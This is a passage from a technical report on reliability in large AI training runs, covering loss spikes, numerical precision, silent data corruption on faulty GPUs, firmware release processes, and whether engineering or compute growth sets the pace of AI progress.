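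Removing the drift also worked. With BF16 multiplication, three methods each prevented the failure in all five runs: z-loss, subtracting the average from the output weights after every step, and using gradient descent with momentum for the last layer alone.

These experiments are unusually clean, but the models were tiny and the learning rate was 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully carry over to larger models under normal conditions.

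There is some evidence that precision matters in large runs too. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a large run of a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The team traced most of its loss spikes to low precision and extreme activations. Calculating word positions in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. BF16 could also make two experts' scores look equal, so that the router sent a token to the wrong one. Because BF16 can't represent every whole number above 256, the software miscounted the tokens each expert received.

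After obvious loss spikes, the InfiX-V1 team limited the size of values inside the experts. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit, so the limit improved learning as well as smoothing the curve.

### How much time spikes still cost

In most recent runs with published results, including Llama 3, spikes have caused little delay. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still describes stability as a significant challenge, but DeepSeek's software handles spikes automatically. When it detects one, it rolls training back a short way and temporarily uses routing choices computed in advance, so the router and the rest of the model no longer update in sync. DeepSeek reports that the total overhead was negligible. It also limited some values in the feed-forward layers to between −10 and 10 throughout training.

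Even PaLM's training probably lost only a few percent of its time to loss spikes. If Google repeated 200 to 500 steps after each of 20 spikes, it repeated 4,000 to 10,000 steps in total. That would be 2–4% of a 230,000-step run like DeepSeek's earlier one.

These examples are mostly successful runs, however. Few teams publish failures like Marin's and AuroraGPT's, so the average cost may be higher.

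Spike counts also depend on how a spike is defined. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of spikes with Muon-type optimizers, compares each loss with the median of the previous 101 losses. This catches sudden jumps but can miss a loss that rises and stays high. Outsiders can try their own definitions on the logs from 58 training runs released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models.

Slower learning may be the bigger problem. A team can avoid many spikes by lowering the learning rate, but the model then learns less from each step. In Takase and colleagues' test of a model with 13 billion weights, the standard version was stable at a learning rate of 0.0001 and reached a perplexity of 15.12 on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The version with scaled embeddings reached a similar 15.25 at that rate, but improved to 14.47 at 0.0003, where the standard version failed. Goodput doesn't measure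 this slowdown, because a run with a low learning rate can keep every step it computes.

### Algorithm or infrastructure?

A loss spike can be both an algorithmic and an infrastructure fault. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Adam optimizer caused a drift that destroyed the run only when the last layer used low-precision arithmetic, which engineers choose because it is faster. Fixing either the drift or the precision was enough to prevent the failure.

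Foreman and colleagues considered two explanations for AuroraGPT's failure at 80 billion weights: an "algorithmic limit" and the number format. Both may likewise be right.

More computing power can replace some of this engineering. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer prevents time-bomb spikes, but it runs at a fraction of BF16's speed and doubles the memory needed for the output values. A lower learning rate also improves stability but requires more training steps. z-loss adds almost no computation, so a team that knows about it can use that computing power for training instead. Hardware failures are different because adding chips makes the problem worse.

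## Experiments on hardware that computes wrong answers

The remedies for loss spikes don't account for silent data corruption (SDC), in which a chip computes a wrong answer without signaling an error. Researchers have studied SDC by training models on machines they knew to be faulty and by adding errors to training on healthy ones.

### Why the chip reports no error

A chip's clock gives each circuit a fixed time to produce a result. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain that a manufacturing defect or gradual wear can make a circuit slightly too slow, so the next circuit reads the wrong value. Such a chip may fail only at certain voltages or temperatures, or with certain inputs.

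In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity when the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰. It made no mistakes with inputs in some other ranges.

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects GPU memory by storing extra check bits with each piece of data and using them to repair one flipped bit or detect two. But if an arithmetic unit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory computes check bits for 5 and later confirms that the 5 is intact. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found no correlation between ECC error counts and wrong results. The GPUs' temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal.

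### How one wrong value spreads

The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. In BF16, flipping the last bit of 0.01 changes it by about 0.6%, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁶.

If one of 12 replicas computes a gradient that is too large by e, the average that all 12 receive is too large by e/12. A small error nearly disappears, but an error of 10³⁶ is still enormous after dividing by 12. If the replica computes "not a number" (NaN) instead, the average is also NaN.

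All the replicas apply the same wrong average gradient, so they remain identical. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that comparing the replicas' weights therefore can't reveal this kind of error. The optimizer's running averages also carry the error into later steps. Gradient clipping limits the damage from a huge value, but it shrinks all the correct gradients by the same factor, so the model learns almost nothing from that step.

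### Training on 15 faulty servers

Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent data corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. The healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

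The first experiment compared the faulty server's results for every attention and feed-forward block with the correct ones, then overwrote the server's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three servers made no errors in this test. In the forward pass, 2.9% of the attention values were wrong on Node 11, the worst server, compared with fewer than two in a billion on Node 6. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long stretches of correct results.

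The second experiment corrected the weights only after each step. The largest gradient error, again on Node 11, was 5.1% of the gradient's length. The error stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15 servers.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while training models from scratch. The loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, although the weights drifted apart. On most faulty servers, the weights drifted at similar rates despite very different error rates. An error seems to push training onto a slightly different path, which then keeps diverging even without further errors. Changing the order of the training data can also make the weights drift, so drift alone doesn't show that a model is worse.

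Fine-tuning had one much worse result. Ma and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a finished model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. These are some of the scores on one set, CosmosQA:

| Server | Score on CosmosQA |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 90.8% |
| Healthy, with the data in a different order | 89.5% |
| Node 11 | 90.6% |
| Node 4 (loss spike, then recovery) | 90.3% |
| Node 7 (loss spike, then recovery) | 90.3% |
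| Node 6 (loss spike near the end) | 0% |

In the first experiment, Node 11 had produced wrong attention values about 17 million times as often as Node 6, yet Node 6 ruined the model. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. Node 6's model might have recovered, as the other two did, if the spike had come earlier.

These results probably overstate the effect on a large run, because each model trained entirely on one faulty server, with no healthy replicas to dilute the errors. They could also understate it, because the tests lasted only a few thousand steps and the checking slowed the chips, which made errors rarer. Node 14 seldom produced errors when Ma and colleagues checked every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked once per step.

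### Which faults training absorbs

Faulty servers are scarce, and researchers can't choose where they fail, so Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 healthy GPUs while training GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights. They completed 7,664 training runs, each with one permanent fault that could cause errors at every step or only occasionally.

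Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with normal quality, meaning a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the number format:

| Format | Normal quality | Changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8, an 8-bit format, as the most resilient, although it crashed most often. Their ranking reflects how little the models that didn't crash varied. A team might well prefer FP8's crashes to slightly damaged models, which are harder to notice.

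Faults had no measurable effect on perplexity when they appeared in 1% of steps or fewer, but began to do harm at 5%. Even with a fault at every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs were above 192. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began later.

The location of the fault mattered more than the format. Errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradient it passes back to the previous layer, crashed about 60% of runs at high fault rates. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging over 16 GPUs, which they say dilutes only the errors in weight gradients. This can't be the whole reason, since the other errors also end up in gradients that the GPUs average. Those errors probably do more harm because one wrong value in a layer's output affects the gradients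 of many weights, and because averaging doesn't dilute a NaN.

A common safeguard is to skip any step whose loss is NaN, which kept many runs from crashing. It doesn't catch errors that leave the loss finite, and some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

### How realistic injected faults are

Other injection experiments disagree about which faults are dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU, and almost all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some faults in the forward pass also do lasting harm. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. Errors in the feed-forward blocks made the loss jump but soon faded. Errors in attention's queries and keys barely moved the loss at first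 but had the largest effect on the final loss. Softmax keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1, which hides the size of the error while the model attends to the wrong tokens.

The teams may disagree partly because they injected different kinds of errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-center GPU and examined 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were NaN or infinity. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking numbers had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Experiments that flip bits at random therefore produce too many enormous errors.

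LLM-PRISM's patterns are more realistic because they come from a simulated H100, but the software still favored single-bit flips. Tung and colleagues' simulation started with memory full of zeros, so a calculation that never ran left a zero behind, whereas in real training it would often leave an old value. Both simulations also modeled faults as circuits stuck permanently at 0 or 1, but many real faults come and go with temperature and load.

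The injected faults were also much more frequent than real ones. LLM-PRISM's lowest fault rate was one step in 1,000. The models were also tiny by current standards. These experiments are good evidence that a given kind of error can damage a model and that existing checks can miss it, but weak evidence about how often that happens in a frontier run, where faults are rarer, training lasts longer, and thousands of replicas or servers may share the result.

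### Meta's seven servers

Real faults can recur. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused the 37 numerical interruptions, an average of about five each. Salpekar and colleagues report that these faults took hours or days to trace, while automation handled most others.

When 32 of 2 trillion weights jumped above ten million, the cause was probably a fault while the server was updating or storing the weights, rather than a corrupted gradient. With Adam, even a huge gradient moves a weight by only a few times the learning rate.

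Engineers found that server by looking up which machine held the weights, but most cases provide no such clue. Meta therefore built a tool that runs the same short training job separately on each server and compares the resulting checkpoints. If every server starts from the same weights and trains on the same data, healthy servers should produce bit-for-bit identical checkpoints, and a server whose checkpoint differs is faulty.

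Comparing results to find faulty hardware works only if the software always does its calculations in the same order, because rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, since 257 rounds down, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs normally use whichever order is fastest. Meta's engineers turned off several of these optimizations for the test, so that a difference would indicate a fault instead of ordinary rounding.

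Tests often miss defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be defective, and only one run produced a different result. At that rate, engineers would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting the defect. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Testing chips once before use isn't enough, because about 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation.

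To find GPUs that compute wrong answers, ByteDance repeats the training steps that went wrong, using the original model and data. Its system, SDCHunter, divides the replicas into two halves, gives both the same batches, and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between pipeline stages. Zheng and colleagues report that fewer than 100 repeated steps are enough to find the suspect group. Training resumes without that group within an hour, and engineers identify the exact GPU later. The method requires calculations to run in a fixed order at all times, which changed ByteDance's training speed by less than 0.01%.

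### How often it happens

Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimated that a silent data corruption (SDC) event affects training every week or two. Llama 3's training had a similar rate, with six cases in 54 days, or one every nine days.

Lei and colleagues' count is more complete because their software checked calculations during training instead of waiting for something to go wrong. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours:

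35,000,000 / 18 ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

The 18 incidents amount to a rate of one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, or one every 19 hours on 100,000. Only three caused a visible failure, so counts based on interruptions may miss most silent data corruption. The rate fell as ByteDance removed bad GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

Google's newer figures also suggest that silent data corruption is more common than it first estimated. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes software that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each chip. The software repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware errors, which works out to about one corrupted step in 6,700. If each step took 20 seconds, as on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, there would be one corrupted step every day and a half, though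 a single bad chip may have corrupted several steps.

### Rare searches and routine restarts

A fault that takes days to trace could delay a run far more than one that automation fixes. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost five to eight minutes per interruption on average, so stopping it for two days to find a fault would have lost as much time as roughly 360 to 580 ordinary interruptions.

Meta probably kept training during most of its searches. The job lost 3–5% of about 74 days, or at most 89 hours, to all causes, and seven searches averaging 13 hours would have used up all of that. The searches must have mostly taken up engineers' time instead of delaying training.

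Training is delayed more when engineers can't tell whether the hardware is at fault. After a loss spike, ByteDance engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Some runs spiked at different steps and others didn't spike at all, which finally pointed to a defective GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that in such cases engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug. Meanwhile, the run may sit idle or save damaged checkpoints.

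Rare faults probably mattered more than common ones for teams that had to search by hand. Automatic replay removes much of that difference. Google once needed many hours to find a faulty machine and now needs a few minutes, though it has to repeat one step in 400. More chips would let a team test more suspect hardware at once, but would also bring more faulty chips. The tests work only after engineers have made the whole training program repeatable.

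However, replay starts only when something looks wrong. Fifteen of Lei and colleagues' 18 incidents caused no visible failure, so without constant checking they would not have delayed training. They might still have made the model slightly worse, and finding out would require training it again without the fault.

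## Whether systems engineering or compute sets the pace

Google's engineers made the whole training program repeatable, so they can now find within minutes a chip that computes wrong answers. Examples like this support the view that engineering decides how fast companies can train better models. The opposing view is that models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power every year. If so, progress depends on the supply of chips, and failures are a minor nuisance.

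### Why engineering might set the pace

Larger training runs have more failures, and runs are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also found that runs last about 1.4 times as long each year, so the clusters have to become about 3.6 times as fast. If each chip became 1.5 times as fast, a run would still need 2.4 times as many chips. At a constant failure rate per chip, it would have 3.3 times as many failures as a run the year before.

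Recovery gets faster only when engineers improve it. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost about 4% of its time. If Meta's engineers had stopped improving their methods while the number of chips grew 2.4 times a year, the loss would have been about 9% after one year, 20% after two and 42% after three. During the fourth year, adding chips would have started to slow the run. These estimates are optimistic, because connecting GPUs takes longer on a bigger cluster.

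This matters most for the companies with the largest clusters. Other teams can reuse much of their work, such as PyTorch's log of communications or Nvidia's published training software.

New hardware also tends to be unreliable at first, as Meta found with Prometheus and Microsoft with its new accelerators. Drawing on two years of managing GPU fleets at Nvidia, Hoffman and Smith warned in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that cloud companies market their capacity as uniform, although the machines differ in hardware and in hidden settings. Installation also takes time. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By late 2025, this had fallen to weeks.

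The argument also assumes that few people can fix these problems. Chip rental prices give a rough estimate of their value. Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 GPUs from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for $920 million a month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. At that price, one percentage point of goodput is worth $9.2 million a month, so an engineer who costs $1 million a year would cover that cost by raising goodput by about 0.009 percentage points. A company should therefore keep hiring until nobody else can help. If large losses remain, either suitable engineers are scarce or the losses are hard to remove however much the company spends.

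AI may be making this expertise less scarce. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, reported in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helps staff as much as doing everything four times faster would, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic also reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the code is as good as before.

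These estimates cover research and coding in general. Repairing a cluster also requires access to the machines and sometimes physical work, such as replacing a cable.

### The release process for firmware and drivers

Vinayak Vashishtha is a release engineer who manages updates on a large fleet of custom AI chips. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (2026), he writes that the process for releasing firmware (the software built into devices), drivers and similar components "now sets the limit on how much useful work an AI cluster delivers".

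He reasons that hardware fails constantly at this scale, most fixes are firmware or software, and a fix helps only once it reaches every affected machine. A single release often changes most of the components, and every version has to work with the others. His team first runs each release on test machines, moving them to the new version and back 20 times over four days. The team then rolls out the update region by region over two weeks.

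One rollout stopped automatically after six days because too many machines in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. A known hardware fault had already left those machines stuck for hours, and the restart only exposed the problem. The team changed the automatic check to ignore machines that were unhealthy before the update, and finished the rollout nine days later.

Another release lowered the power limit of each chip so that a full rack would stay within its power budget. Every component passed its own test, but steps in a standard training benchmark took 5% longer. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown, but nobody had told the people responsible for the speed test. Vashishtha's team shipped the previous version instead and lost three days.

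These incidents show that releases are difficult, but Vashishtha's arithmetic doesn't support the claim that releases set the limit. He considers a job that fails every three hours, saves every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart. It loses half an hour per failure, or a sixth of its time. Suppose a firmware fix would prevent a tenth of the failures. Testing takes four days, and the average machine waits another week for the update. The job therefore runs for 11 days without a 1.7% improvement and loses about 4.4 hours of training. If saves are quick, saving every 10 minutes would cut the loss from 17% to 11% without new firmware.

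A bad release can do more damage than a slow one. If the lower power limit had reached a cluster of 110,000 GPUs, the 5% slowdown would have been like losing 5,200 of them while it lasted.

Meta describes a similar burden in an engineering post on how it maintains its training clusters. It updates more than 50 components, and many updates overlap. However, it takes only a few servers out of service at a time, so the rest keep working. Low-level software can differ between servers for a while, as long as each job's own software is the same everywhere. Llama 3's run had 47 planned stops in 54 days, some of them for firmware. The run lost at most 17 minutes per interruption on average. If each planned stop took that long, together they used up about 1% of the run.

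### When broken hardware is a software problem

Most interruptions in Meta's counts began with a broken part, so they seem to be evidence about hardware. People who think systems engineering sets the pace count them as evidence about software, because better software reduced the losses. By that reasoning, almost any limit would be a software limit, including every shortage of compute, because a better algorithm can also make up for slow chips.

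It's more useful to ask how much lost time each remedy would prevent. The time a run loses is the number of failures multiplied by the average time lost to each one. Hardware largely determines how often parts break, and software largely determines how long the run stops. The division isn't strict, since Meta lowered its failure rate partly by removing bad GPUs sooner.

Companies can also improve reliability by adding spare hardware. In Prometheus, up to one GPU in nine is a spare, but spares help little without software that quickly moves the job onto them.

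Time lost to broken hardware is therefore evidence of an engineering limit only if better engineering would recover it. On Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, FT-HSDP is projected to raise effective training time from 44% to 80%, which would remove almost two-thirds of the lost time without making any chip more reliable.

### The case for compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. For AI models of all kinds, it found growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. By its count, training computation for leading language models has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. Even an unrealistic improvement in goodput, from 1% to 100%, would provide only a 100-fold gain.

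Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Scale's contribution is hard to measure because training methods and data improved over the same years. Epoch AI acknowledges that estimates of software progress rest on limited data, and that different statistical assumptions could change some of them almost tenfold. Some of the new methods also save much more compute at large scale than at small scale, so part of what looks like software progress may depend on compute.

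Companies with less compute have a clear handicap, because they find it harder both to run experiments and to train large models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Spending on AI infrastructure has outgrown the supply of chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It identifies the main limit as electricity for data centers in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026. Demand for the most advanced production at TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, was about three times capacity, and a new factory takes two to four years or more to build.

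Memory was also in short supply. A gigabyte of the fast memory that AI chips use takes three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) also reports a shortage of chip packaging. In October, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reported that slow permits and shortages of equipment and workers were holding up data centers. Better training software would not directly fix any of these problems, though it would get more work out of the chips that do arrive.

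AI companies also report that they lack compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in early 2026 but grew 80-fold on an annualized basis. *Anthropic CEO: 80x Q1 Growth Explains Claude's Compute Problems*, a news item about his remarks, reports that Anthropic could not buy and deploy compute fast enough. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May.

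Much of this shortage is in computing for customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for text from AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Companies can use many of the same chips for training and for customers, so a shortage in one can spread to the other. However, Amodei's remarks don't show that the shortage delayed a training run.

The shortage may also be easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. If those prices are hourly, the lower one is close to the $11.50 per GPU-hour that Google agreed to pay in June, so the price may only have returned to an earlier level. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview: AI Chips* (2026), updated on 18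 November, still describes demand as exceeding supply.

### Goodput and MFU as months of compute growth

Engineering gains and compute growth can go on one scale. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^t in t years. A gain of factor g from better engineering is therefore worth:

t = ln(g) / ln(G) years of compute growth

Raising goodput from 85% to 100% would increase useful computation by a factor of 1.18. If compute grows fivefold per year, it produces the same increase in ln(1.18) / ln(5) ≈ 0.10 years, or about five weeks.

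The table uses three growth rates. Five is Epoch AI's latest rate for training compute, and four is the low end of its range. The third, 2.5, is the yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

| Improvement | Worth at 5× a year | Worth at 4× a year | Worth at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput from 90% to 91% | 2.5 days | 3 days | 4.5 days |
| Goodput from 85% to 100% | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
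| Goodput from 44% to 72% (FT-HSDP as tested) | 3.7 months | 4.3 months | 6.4 months |
| Goodput from 44% to 80% (FT-HSDP as projected) | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 7.8 months |
| MFU from 40% to 50% | 1.7 months | 1.9 months | 2.9 months |
| MFU from 10% to 21% (Microsoft's new accelerators) | 5.5 months | 6.4 months | 9.7 months |
| MFU from 11% to 40% | 10 months | 11 months | 17 months |

The last row is about xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of about 11%, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called this "appallingly low", although most competitors struggled to get above 40%. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called the figure "embarrassingly low" in a memo and set a target of 50% within months. At 11%, 500,000 GPUs do about as much work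 as 137,500 would at 40%.

xAI's 11% may not be comparable with Llama 3's 38–43%, which describes a single run. The Information attributes low utilization partly to pauses between experiments, so xAI's figure might include idle GPUs. If it does, better planning could raise it without faster code. Either way, poor use of working chips seems to have wasted far more of xAI's compute than failures did at any company with published goodput.

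Engineering gains look small beside fivefold growth in compute partly because that growth is so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 each year. If a company waited five weeks to get 18% more compute, it would pay about 13% more for the run, or $130 million more on a $1 billion run. Better goodput would provide the same useful computation on the chips the company already has.

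Compute growth also depends on engineering. Epoch AI's trend counts computation in runs that produced models, and those runs were possible because engineers had learned to operate larger clusters. If a company can also install each new cluster and get it working two months sooner, it moves its compute growth forward by two months, which is more than Prometheus would gain from perfect goodput.

If compute growth slows, the same engineering gain will be worth more months of compute growth. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, while OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects leading companies to run out of room to increase their share of the total within a few years. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more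 than double every year. Epoch AI also expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach a practical limit of about nine months.

### How far researchers can replace compute

Most computing power for research and development goes to training models or running experiments, so extra researchers may be of little use without extra chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research effort depends on compute C and labor L:

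effort = (γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here γ determines how much compute counts relative to labor. If both count equally and compute stays the same, ten times as much labor has these effects:

| Elasticity σ | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have bought much more compute per employee:

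ln(C / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can replace a lot of compute. Their second model instead used the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company can afford. These experiments get more expensive as frontier models grow, even when chips get cheaper. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

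The second result is especially weak because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on how companies divide compute between experiments and training. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant in their data, so they can't use the data to estimate how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

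Better data on how companies split compute between experiments and training would also show how much training failures matter. At OpenAI's reported ratio, training takes three-quarters of the combined compute, so losing 15% of training compute to failures wastes about 11% of the total. If experiments took three-quarters instead, the same loss would waste about 4%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

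*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that depend on each other. It assumes, without measuring it, that σ is between 0 and 1, which means the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. If that assumption is right and cluster repair is one of those tasks, the people who keep training runs going would become more important as AI takes over other work.

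### Testimony from inside Anthropic

The most detailed recent evidence about research speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

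METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. This is evidence against the simplest form of the compute view, that a company's pace depends only on the size of its training runs. But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

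Compute for experiments may explain part of the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this model, doubling progress through labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor, and doubling it through compute alone takes 4.7 times as much compute. If AI makes researchers k times as productive, a company has good reason to increase its research compute k times too. Progress then becomes k times as fast, with 55% of the improvement coming from labor and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI assistance and 36% for compute.

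This argument depends on whether Anthropic could get the extra compute at a steady price. If each additional chip was harder to obtain, the company would have added fewer, and AI assistance would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that, in Tadepalli's own calculations, AI's share returns to 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount used doubled. Barlark publishes articles written by an AI model, so its summary is a weak source.

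Barlark also quotes a researcher from METR's interviews who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This fits Tadepalli's account, although METR did not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next year. The researcher didn't mention broken hardware, but people who design experiments may not notice failures that other engineers handle for them.

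In Greenblatt's model, raising the goodput of research compute from 85% to 100% would also make progress about 8% faster, while 18% more research labor would make it about 9% faster. The model's exponents are guesses, but reliability would have to improve dramatically to double the pace.

Research and engineering also overlap. Ted Moskovitz leads a team at Anthropic that tries to work out "how to turn compute into smarter models", as he put it in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. The team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. A badly designed run can waste all its GPU-hours even if its goodput is excellent.

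### Delays to frontier models

Companies rarely explain why a frontier model is late. In the best-documented case of engineering affecting the schedule, GPT-4.5's expected finish date moved earlier as OpenAI's engineers fixed problems.

xAI's first Colossus cluster is a less certain case. Tom's Hardware reported that its mixture of different chips made it unsuitable for training Grok, xAI's model, and that Musk was preparing a second cluster that uses only Blackwell chips. In synchronous training, faster chips have to wait for slower ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. If the report is right, xAI owned more than 220,000 accelerators that it couldn't combine well for its most important job.

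Tom's Hardware also mentions another explanation, that xAI may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole cluster and part of the second one for up to $15 billion a year, so the chips were clearly still useful. Computing for customers rarely needs a whole cluster to work in step, so mixed hardware matters less for that work. None of this shows that a version of Grok came out late.

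Chips can also arrive late. Google's agreement with xAI lets Google withdraw if the GPUs are not available by 30 September 2026, after a month's grace. The companies evidently considered late delivery a serious risk, but the clause doesn't show that the GPUs were late or that a late delivery would have delayed a Gemini model.

### The four senses of setting the pace

Failures generally waste only a small share of compute on the best-run clusters. Published goodput on recent large runs is usually between 85% and 97%, and raising it to 100% would be worth at most about six weeks of compute growth at current rates. Counting Prometheus's spare GPUs as waste would increase this to nine to eleven weeks. The wasted share is more likely to be large if it includes slow code and idle chips as well as failures. Raising xAI's low MFU could be worth most of a year of growth.

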